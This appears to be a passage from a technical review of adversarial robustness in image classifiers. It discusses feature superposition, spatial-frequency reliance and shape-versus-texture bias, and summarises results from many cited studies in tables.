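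Adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features in larger networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer uses, giving less weight to those that are rarely or weakly active. If $p_i$ is dictionary entry $i$'s share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

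$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active entries give $F = 4$. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features. On ten-class tasks, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose as much as fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it does not.

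This contradicts the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition. It is weaker evidence against the claim that interference causes vulnerability, because $F$ measures how activity is spread across features, not how much their directions overlap. A network could store more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result may also be compatible with these findings, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten.

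Using fewer features does not necessarily make a network's computation simpler in every respect. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared ordinary training of GPT-2 Small, a language model, with adversarial training in which the attacks altered its internal representations of words. Both versions could still work out which of two people named in a sentence should receive something. The robust version used 26% fewer autoencoder features for this task (1,196 against 1,612). Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections, or circuit, that reproduced a given share of the behaviour.

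| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit is smaller than the ordinary model's only when it has to reproduce at least 90% of the behaviour. The ordinary model seems to produce most of the behaviour through a small set of connections and the rest through many weak ones, and adversarial training reduces the number of weak ones. This resembles the removal of dense mixtures, but Elimadi did not test for them, and a language task is only indirect evidence about images.

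### Features that classes share

In Li and Li's data, each class has its own features, but real classes often share features, as cars and trucks share wheels. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on shared features. For each class, they recorded how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributed to the class's score on attacked pictures. They then compared these contributions between classes and took similarity as evidence of shared features.

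During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the similarity between classes rose until about epoch 108, when the network was most robust on new pictures. By epoch 200, both the similarity and the robust accuracy on new pictures had fallen sharply. Wei and colleagues argue that wheels help separate cars and trucks from the other eight classes but also raise the truck score on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on details found only in cars. It then has less other evidence to use when an attacker disturbs those details.

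Their comparison with softer labels supports this. A label from a teacher network can give a car picture some probability of being a truck, which reduces the penalty for using wheels as a feature. With such labels, the similarity between classes hardly changed from the most robust epoch to the last, and robust accuracy fell less.

If this account is right, a network can become less robust by losing robust features that several classes share, an important possibility that sorting features into robust and non-robust leaves out. But superposition makes the measurement ambiguous, because two classes can have similar lists either by using the same feature or by using different features stored on the same units. Sharing features should help robustness, while storing different features on the same units should harm it. Robustness rose and fell with the measured similarity, which suggests that most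 of the overlap in these networks comes from shared features, but researchers would have to separate the features within the layer to confirm this.

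## Low-frequency reliance in robust models

We have no list of strong and faint features for photographs, as we do for the small models' data. Spatial frequency, which measures how finely a pattern varies across a picture, is a rough substitute because coarse patterns in photographs tend to be strong and fine ones faint. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse patterns. If that reliance makes them robust, training a network to use coarse patterns should make it robust without any attacks or smoothness penalties.

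### Spatial frequency in a photograph

In a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a zebra standing in tall grass, the body is one dark region with brighter ones on either side, so the brightness goes through about one cycle from left to right. If 15 pairs of black and white stripes cover half the width, the stripes have a frequency of 30 cycles per image. Blades of grass that repeat every four pixels have a frequency of 56. The finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark pixels, at 112 cycles per image. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so their limit is 16. Blurring the photograph removes the blades of grass first and then the stripes, leaving a body that could be a horse's.

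The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position. A low-pass filter deletes the waves above a chosen frequency, and a high-pass filter deletes those below it. With suitable scaling, the squared strengths of the waves add up to the squared l2 length of the picture. The same holds for a perturbation, so an attacker with an l2 budget has to divide that budget among the frequencies.

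Networks can use both low-frequency and high-frequency patterns. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% on low-pass pictures that looked like blobs of colour, and reached about 50% on high-pass pictures in which people can see almost nothing. They suggest that these nearly invisible patterns are related to the useful, non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

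### Slow patterns and slow functions

The word "frequency" has another use in this literature. Researchers call a function from pictures to scores low-frequency if its scores change slowly as the picture changes. This property is smoothness, which differs from relying on patterns that vary slowly across the picture.

A classifier that relies on low spatial frequencies can be far more sensitive, relative to its margin, than one that relies on high frequencies. Suppose that pictures of one class have an average brightness of 0.501, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pictures of another have 0.499. A classifier that compares the average with 0.5 uses only the lowest spatial frequency, yet changing every pixel by just over 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, flips its prediction. Now suppose instead that each class has a checkerboard of single pixels, 0.3 above and below grey, with the light and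 dark squares swapped between the classes. A classifier that reads the checkerboard uses the highest spatial frequency, but an attacker has to change the pixels by 0.3 to erase the pattern.

The two meanings of "low frequency" are easy to mix up. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) mentions that robust networks rely on low spatial frequencies and cites a paper on networks' tendency to learn low-frequency functions. That tendency doesn't show which spatial frequencies a network uses.

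### Why coarse patterns are harder to erase

In photographs, however, the two properties are linked, because coarse patterns are usually stronger than fine ones. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) say in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that the power of natural images falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency. Power is squared strength, so strength falls as $1/f$, and a wave at 2 cycles per image is typically eight times as strong as one at 16.

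Goh's formula for linear features shows how this affects robustness. Let a feature be the signed strength of one wave, with a standard deviation of $4/f$ across pictures. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε can lower the feature's usefulness by ε divided by this standard deviation, or $\varepsilon f/4$. So after scaling to unit variance, a wave feature's sensitivity is proportional to its frequency. With ε = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 at 2 cycles per image and 2 at 16. If both waves start with a usefulness of 0.6, the coarse one falls to 0.35 and the fine one to −1.4.

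In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) measured the ratio of image power to perturbation power at each frequency for several kinds of noise and attack, including PGD. The ratio fell steeply as frequency rose. They call low-frequency features robust and high-frequency ones non-robust, but add that low-frequency features alone do not give high accuracy.

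This is only a tendency, for two reasons. First, the ratio describes perturbations that spread their power over many frequencies, but an attacker who knows that a network uses coarse patterns can concentrate the whole perturbation on those. Second, a strong wave may not be useful. Overall brightness varies a great deal between photographs but is a poor guide to what is in them. In the example, a wave at 2 cycles per image with a clean usefulness of only 0.2 would drop to −0.05 under attack. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) argues that class boundaries lie farthest away along low frequencies because pictures vary most there. That follows only if the differences between classes are also large there.

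### What the observations show

Yin and colleagues introduced the Fourier heat map, which records how often a network errs when they add a single wave of fixed length to the picture. On CIFAR-10 they used an l2 length of 4, far more than the usual attack budget of 0.5, and tried every frequency and direction. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on pictures with random noise both greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies and slightly increased them at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues added noise of length 8 containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

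They also computed the spectrum of PGD perturbations. Perturbations against the ordinary network had about equal power at all frequencies. Those against the adversarially trained network had most of their power at low frequencies, much like the photographs themselves. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) likewise reports that the middle and high frequencies of an adversarial example fool standard networks, while the low and middle frequencies fool robust ones.

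Li and colleagues tested networks' reliance on low frequencies without attacking them, using hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another. They varied the frequency at which the two were divided. A network that relies more on low frequencies switches to the label of the low-frequency image at a lower dividing frequency. They applied this test and a spectral analysis of attacks to 15 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, plus two of their own with a blurring or compressing layer in front. All the robust networks relied more on low frequencies than ordinary ones did, and the lower the frequencies in the smallest successful perturbation, the larger that perturbation had to be.

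The same paper includes two more networks, one trained to imitate brain recordings from mice and the other to imitate recordings from monkeys. The table compares each with an ordinary network of the same design. The middle column gives the average size of the smallest successful l-infinity perturbation, in units of 1/255. The last column gives the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lies, as a fraction of the sampling frequency.

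| Network | Smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (CIFAR-10) | 1.34 | 0.442 |
| Mouse-guided | 3.09 | 0.316 |
| Ordinary (Tiny-ImageNet) | 1.93 | 0.316 |
| Monkey-guided | 2.64 | 0.306 |

Monkey recordings made the network 37% harder to fool but hardly changed the spectrum of the attacks, although the hybrid pictures showed a small shift. Li and colleagues suspect that the recordings give the network robust features that are not coarse.

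These observations don't show whether low-frequency reliance causes robustness or results from it. The spectrum of a perturbation mostly reflects the spectrum of the input gradient, so it shows where a network is still sensitive. If adversarial training only lowered relative sensitivity, it would first reduce the network's use of faint, fine patterns, since these add the most sensitivity for the evidence they supply. The remaining sensitivity would then lie at low frequencies. The same observations would follow if a preference for coarse patterns caused the robustness.

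### Training on low-pass pictures

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 images from which they had removed all horizontal and vertical frequencies above 8 cycles per image. They then measured its accuracy, in percent, on test images filtered at different cutoffs and on unfiltered images under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

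| Training | Up to 2 cycles | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | Complete pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.60 | 17.93 | 46.71 | 94.43 | 0.0 |
| Low-pass pictures | 18.41 | 45.29 | 91.45 | 92.03 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 29.74 | 57.82 | 78.63 | 81.98 | 51.69 |

The network trained on low-pass images gains almost no accuracy when fine detail is restored, so it relies on frequencies below the cutoff. Yet it has no adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, low-pass training also gave 0.0% accuracy under PGD, while adversarial training gave 27.81% and 23.33%, respectively.

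Attacks on this network put most of their power below the cutoff. Deleting the fine waves removed one set of faint patterns, but the network could still use faint patterns among the coarse waves, and nothing in its training discouraged that. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence for the same reason. Yin and colleagues point out that an ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker can look for errors at the low ones.

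The low-frequency account could still be right if the cutoff was too high. The adversarially trained network is the most accurate of the three on pictures with nothing above 4 cycles, so it makes better use of the coarsest content. The experiment therefore rules out a preference for the lower half of the spectrum as a sufficient cause of robustness, but not a preference for even lower frequencies.

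Li and colleagues seem to disagree with Huang and colleagues, since they report that a fixed blurring layer in front of a ResNet-18 works as a defence. Their blur has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the strength of a wave at 4 cycles per image and cuts one at 8 cycles to 6%. But they measured the size of the smallest successful perturbation, which can grow several times over while accuracy at 8/255 stays at zero. For their mouse-guided network, for example, this size averaged 3.09/255 with a standard deviation of 1.61/255, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 would be enough to fool the network on nearly every picture. A blurring layer is also a weak constraint, because the layers behind it can amplify whatever it weakens.

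### Changing the gradient's spectrum but not its size

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, worked on the gradient instead of the pictures. They took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient (which they call the Jacobian) and computed, along each row and column, the product

$$B = \prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $M_i$ is the strength of the gradient at frequency $i$. The exponents fall in equal steps from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest, and training rewards a large total. With three frequencies the exponents are 1, 0 and −1, so $B$ is the lowest strength divided by the highest. Strengths of 6, 3 and 2 give 3, and so do strengths of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. Because the exponents add up to zero, shrinking the gradient does not change $B$. The term therefore rewards coarse gradients without rewarding small ones,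 which is the separation between spatial frequency and smoothness that this question needs.

The results are for a version of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 50-step PGD at 8/255. The figures are percentages, and a dash marks a network that was not tested with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.11 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary, with frequency term | 93.13 | 0 | – |
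| FGSM | 84.80 | 0.01 | 0 |
| FGSM, with frequency term | 79.94 | 46.32 | 43.19 |
| FGSM, with GradAlign | 80.07 | 46.97 | 43.74 |
| PGD | 79.31 | 49.63 | 46.58 |

The term alone did not improve robustness. However, it shifted the gradient only moderately, away from the highest frequencies but not as far as the very lowest, where adversarial training concentrates it. Heavier settings that did concentrate it there gave poorer results overall.

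Adding the frequency term to training on FGSM examples raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 46%. This gain shouldn't be credited to low frequencies, because training on FGSM examples tends to collapse, as it did for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and anything that prevents the collapse allows the adversarial examples to produce robustness as they normally would. GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way throughout the neighbourhood of an image, doesn't involve frequency and does slightly better. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, GradAlign gave 46.63% under PGD, while the frequency term gave 19.64% with large swings between runs. So the frequency term seems to stabilise one-step adversarial training, but less dependably than GradAlign.

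### The band that people use

Subramanian and colleagues used critical band masking, a method from hearing research, to measure which frequencies people and networks need. They asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort greyscale ImageNet pictures at 20% contrast into 16 categories. They added noise to each picture, confined to one octave (a band whose top frequency is twice its bottom one). They then found how much noise in each of seven octaves lowered accuracy to 50%. Noise does the most harm at the frequencies an observer depends on, so a bell curve fitted to these thresholds describes the observer's "channel".

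The human channel is one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. In the zebra photograph, the stripes fall in this band and the outline of the body mostly falls below it. The network channels range in width from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose channel has a highest frequency 63 times its lowest.

In a series of ResNet-50s trained with l2 budgets from 0 to 5, channel width mostly rose with robust accuracy, although one might expect adversarial training to narrow the channel. The more robust networks were also more sensitive to noise at their most sensitive frequency. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks.

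Subramanian and colleagues see no conflict with the findings on low-frequency reliance, because the network channel is centred on low frequencies and widens around them. The low contrast of the pictures may also contribute to the width. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes smaller than its perturbation budget. At 20% contrast, every pattern in the picture has a fifth of its usual strength, so more of the evidence in the image may be too weak for a robust network to use, and moderate noise at almost any frequency could then change the network's decision. If so, the wide channel reflects how robust networks handle weak signals more than which frequencies they rely on.

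Subramanian and colleagues suggest from these results that narrowing a network's channel to match the human one might make the network more robust. Their adversarially trained networks show the opposite pattern, but a correlation in either direction cannot show whether narrowing the channel would improve robustness.

### Steering networks towards a band

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks from earlier work whose last hidden layer had been trained to resemble brain scans of people looking at pictures. These "neurally guided" networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when the scans come from later stages of the visual system. Shao and colleagues computed the spatial frequency spectrum of attacks on seven guided networks and the control networks, and correlated the share of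 power in each band with the gain in robustness.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 suggests that the human channel is the explanation. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and scrambled 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Scrambling kept the strength of every wave but randomly shifted the waves outside a chosen frequency band, destroying the patterns they form. The network could then learn only from the chosen band in those pictures. The test pictures were not scrambled. They trained each version five times and attacked it with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

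Steering networks towards the human channel lowered their robustness, and scrambling more of the pictures lowered it further. The spectrum of the attacks confirmed that the networks had shifted towards the intended band. Steering them towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies came closer to the profile of the guided networks, but still left them less robust than ordinary training did.

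Steering networks towards low frequencies alone had little effect on robustness or helped slightly. In a separate comparison with matched training, two of the low-frequency networks shifted about two and up to four times as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks. One was no more robust than any guided network. The other was only as robust as a network guided by a single later visual area, which had itself barely shifted. When Shao and colleagues used ordinary filtering instead of scrambling, as Huang and colleagues had, robustness did not improve.

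They also reversed the procedure and scrambled only one band, to see which band a network can do without. Scrambling the human channel lowered robustness, and scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered it more. An ordinary network thus seems to get some of whatever robustness it has from the coarsest patterns, even though directing a network to them adds little robustness.

### Mostly a by-product

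These interventions fit the view that low-frequency reliance is mostly a consequence of robustness. Training that lowers relative sensitivity moves a network towards strong features, just as it moved weight towards the high-variance direction in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues. Many of the strong features in photographs are coarse, so the network relies more on low frequencies. Making a network rely on low frequencies does not make it robust, because many coarse features are faint. A slight preference for the lowest frequencies may help a little by excluding some of the worst features, which would explain the small gains found by Shao and colleagues.

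If this is right, the size of the shift should depend on the images. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that it does. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary networks were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the whole spectrum without reversing that pattern. A network can therefore become robust without a large shift from high to low frequencies.

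Maiya and colleagues also restricted the attacks used in adversarial training to one band of frequencies at a time. Each network became robust to attacks in its training band, including when that was the lowest band. Huang and colleagues' low-pass network lacked this robustness because, although it used coarse patterns, nothing had reduced its sensitivity to small changes in them. As Maiya and colleagues gave low frequencies more weight in the training attacks, ImageNet networks became more robust and less accurate on clean pictures, but at a weight of 0.9 their robustness fell steeply. Robustness also fell steeply on CIFAR-10, because attackers of those networks can exploit the high frequencies that such training neglects.

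### Fog and contrast

Adversarial training makes networks more robust to attacks but less accurate under some everyday changes to a picture, such as fog and reduced contrast. Fog adds a smooth haze, and lowering the contrast weakens every pattern, so both alter mainly the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on these and other corruptions and averaged the results over five levels of severity. The low-pass network filters out high frequencies from its input. All figures are percentages.

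| Network | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 90 | 82 | 68 | 73 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 73 | 77 | 83 | 82 |
| Training on random noise | 94 | 72 | 57 | 92 | 79 |
| Low-pass filter | 92 | 82 | 69 | 74 | 89 |

The results for fog are clearer than those for contrast. Fog lowers the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ordinary network by 6 points and that of their adversarially trained network by about 15. For Chan and colleagues' networks, the drops are 7 and 23 points. When contrast is reduced, Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network loses fewer points from its clean accuracy than the ordinary one does, but Chan and colleagues' loses about twice as many (38 against 18). Whether adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to low contrast therefore depends on the networks and on how one accounts for the adversarially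 trained network's lower clean accuracy.

Robust networks do worse in fog than ordinary ones, which is evidence that robust training changes which features a network uses. Reduced sensitivity to the same features would not obviously explain the difference. The ordinary network probably does better because it can use fine detail, which fog disturbs less, while the robust network makes little use of that detail. Adding a low-pass filter to an ordinary network also lowers its accuracy in fog, by 8 points, which supports this explanation.

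But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Real fog has a spatial structure that its spectrum does not capture. It also reduces the contrast of everything behind it, and a network trained to be less sensitive to small changes may also be less sensitive to this weakened evidence. Any accuracy lost this way would come from reduced sensitivity rather than a change of features, and these experiments do not separate the two.

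Low local sensitivity also does not guarantee robustness to changes as large as heavy fog. Fog changes pixel values by many times more than a budget of 8/255 allows, and it does so at the low frequencies on which robust networks depend most.

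## Shape and texture in robust models

Shape and texture are more familiar terms than spatial frequency for describing what a classifier uses. For example, a network could recognise a zebra by its outline or by its stripes. Adversarially trained networks seem to favour shape, and researchers often take this as evidence that these networks use different features from ordinary ones. Most of this evidence comes from a single test, and researchers now disagree about what the test measures.

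### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They made the pictures with style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The set has 1,280 pictures in 16 everyday categories. In 80 of the pictures, the shape and texture come from the same category, which leaves 1,200 for the test.

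The tester converts the network's 1,000 class probabilities into one score for each category and takes the highest. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither cue don't count. A network that gives the shape 200 times, the texture 600 times and something else 400 times has a shape bias of 25%. People average 96%, according to Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

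### Shape bias after adversarial training

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. The adversarial training used an l2 budget of 3, and they tested robustness with the same seven-step PGD attack.

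| Network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.5 | 0.2 | 26.4 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 39.8 | 22.3 | 65.3 |
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.8 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 43.6 | 31.2 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.4 | 22.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 57.9 | 36.1 | 70.4 |

They also tested the networks on photographs altered to disrupt one of the cues. For each pair, they altered only photographs that both versions classified correctly, so both started at 100% accuracy. To weaken or remove texture, they repainted the photographs in random styles, reduced them to pure black and white, or kept only the silhouettes. To remove shape, they cut the photographs into square patches and scrambled the patches.

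| Network | Training | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouette | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 6.3 | 20.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 9.1 | 35.3 | 9.3 | 16.9 |
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 13.7 | 43.5 | 10.2 | 49.7 |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 12.5 | 44.6 | 24.1 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 10.7 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 15.6 | 53.9 | 22.3 | 34.5 |

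Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of picture without texture. However, the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised pictures, and the other networks' gains on them were small. The clearest gains were ResNet-50's on black-and-white pictures and silhouettes.

Scrambling hurts the robust networks more, as we would expect if they rely on shape. But a robust network has lower clean accuracy and probably classifies many of these images by a smaller margin, so any large change might hurt it more. That can't be the whole explanation for ResNet-50, because the robust version is 24 points less accurate than the ordinary one on scrambled images, but only 8 points less accurate on average across 15 common corruptions, such as noise.

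### Three changes in the hidden neurons

Chen and colleagues then looked inside the networks and first found that the filters had become smoother, meaning that neighbouring weights were more alike. They measured this with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Its average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. They describe ResNet-50's filters as smoother too, but their average total variation rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0. Total variation is an imperfect measure of a filter's pattern because it also falls when all the weights shrink together. In a more direct test, adding random noise to the pictures made the first-layer outputs of the ordinary AlexNet rougher but hardly affected those of the robust one.

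As with low spatial frequencies, a spatially smooth filter is not necessarily a smooth function of the pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are 0.5 and 0.4 brighter than the picture's average. A smooth filter adds these values and outputs 0.9, while a rough filter subtracts them and outputs 0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can change either output by up to 0.06, so the two filters have the same Lipschitz constant. But that change is 7% of the smooth filter's output and 60% of the rough filter's.

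Smoother filters therefore support both accounts. A smoother filter detects a different pattern, as the features account predicts, and has lower relative sensitivity, as the smoothing account predicts. In this example, the change of pattern lowers the relative sensitivity, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike and a filter that adds them gets a stronger signal.

Second, the robust networks shifted towards detecting simpler patterns. Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the human-named concept whose location in images best matches where the neuron is active. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the ordinary one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than its ordinary counterpart.

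The robust AlexNet has more texture detectors than the ordinary one, even though it favours shape. Researchers switched off these neurons one at a time and counted how many answers changed on the cue-conflict pictures. Switching off a texture detector changed almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones in the ordinary AlexNet, but about equal numbers in the robust one. A neuron labelled a texture detector may therefore also contribute to shape-based decisions. For example, a neuron labelled "spiralled" can help recognise the round outline of a clock.

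Third, each neuron responded to fewer kinds of input. In AlexNet, the average number of concepts per neuron fell from 26.1 to 22.4. Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves an attacker fewer ways to activate a neuron wrongly. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the number of concepts directly.

The second and third changes concern what neurons detect, so they fit the features account better. But the second is not specific to robust networks. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than an ordinary one, and its shape bias was 81%. After further training on ordinary photographs, it had more object detectors than before and a texture bias of 80%.

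### Making networks shape-biased by other means

If a preference for shape makes networks robust, raising shape bias without training on adversarial examples should help against gradient attacks. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in random artistic styles so that texture is little help in identifying the class. This raised shape bias and made the network more accurate on most distorted pictures, but those distortions are not chosen to fool a particular network, as gradient attacks are. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) calls the idea that more shape bias makes networks more robust "only a hypothesis", because altering the training pictures may also improve robustness in other ways.

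Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50s with different training methods against PGD attacks at a very small budget of 0.5/255. The most robust were all adversarially trained, and among these, robust accuracy peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias and robust accuracy were not significantly correlated. One of these, trained on stylised pictures, had a shape bias of 0.81, which was higher than that of the most robust networks, but it was less robust than they were.

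Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, raised shape bias with data from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so captures mainly edges. They trained a student network, a ResNet-34, on the original ImageNet photographs to match both the true labels and the predictions of a teacher trained on event recordings of ImageNet. The student's shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.38. For comparison, they trained another student whose teacher had learned from imitation event data, made from the difference between two altered views of the same photograph. The last column below is the area under the curve of accuracy against PGD budget, so higher means more robust. The other figures are percentages.

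| Training of the ResNet-34 | Clean | Sketches | Area under PGD curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 28.1 | 8.9 |
| Imitation-event teacher | 71.8 | 20.5 | 10.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 21.3 | 24.1 |

The event-camera teacher produced about 15% of the gain that adversarial training did. Kihara and colleagues claim an improvement only for attack budgets up to 1/255 and did not run AutoAttack. The two most robust networks were worse than the ordinary one at recognising sketches, so better recognition of drawn shapes isn't necessary for these gains.

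Two further results show that relying more on shape does not always make a network more robust. The event-camera teacher shifted all five architectures tested towards shape, but it lowered PGD accuracy at 1/255 in the two largest, by 9.4 points in RepLKNet and 2.8 points in ConvNeXt. When the ResNet-34s were retrained with a stronger modern recipe, the student still scored two points higher than the ordinary network on sketches but was no longer more robust.

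Shape bias thus looks more like a by-product of adversarial training than a cause of robustness. A small perturbation can hide a faint texture but can't redraw an outline, so adversarial training discourages the use of faint textures, and the network then relies on shape more often when shape and texture conflict. Stylised training makes texture uninformative but doesn't penalise sensitivity to faint details of edges, which the network can still use. The network trained on low-pass pictures failed for a similar reason.

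### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that cue-conflict tests measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture indicate different classes, not how much it relies on each cue in an ordinary photograph, where both indicate the same class. A network might follow texture in cue-conflict images because the texture is more prominent, yet lose little accuracy when texture is removed from photographs.

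They also criticise the pictures. The texture of a chair can include recognisable pieces of chairs, so the texture cue contains some shape. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict pictures but the texture in only 42%. They also object that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ordinary ResNets with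 fewer and fewer bits, shape bias rose even though the networks became worse at recognising both cues.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by weakening it and checking how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They scrambled a 3×3 grid of patches to disrupt overall shape, and a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

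| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

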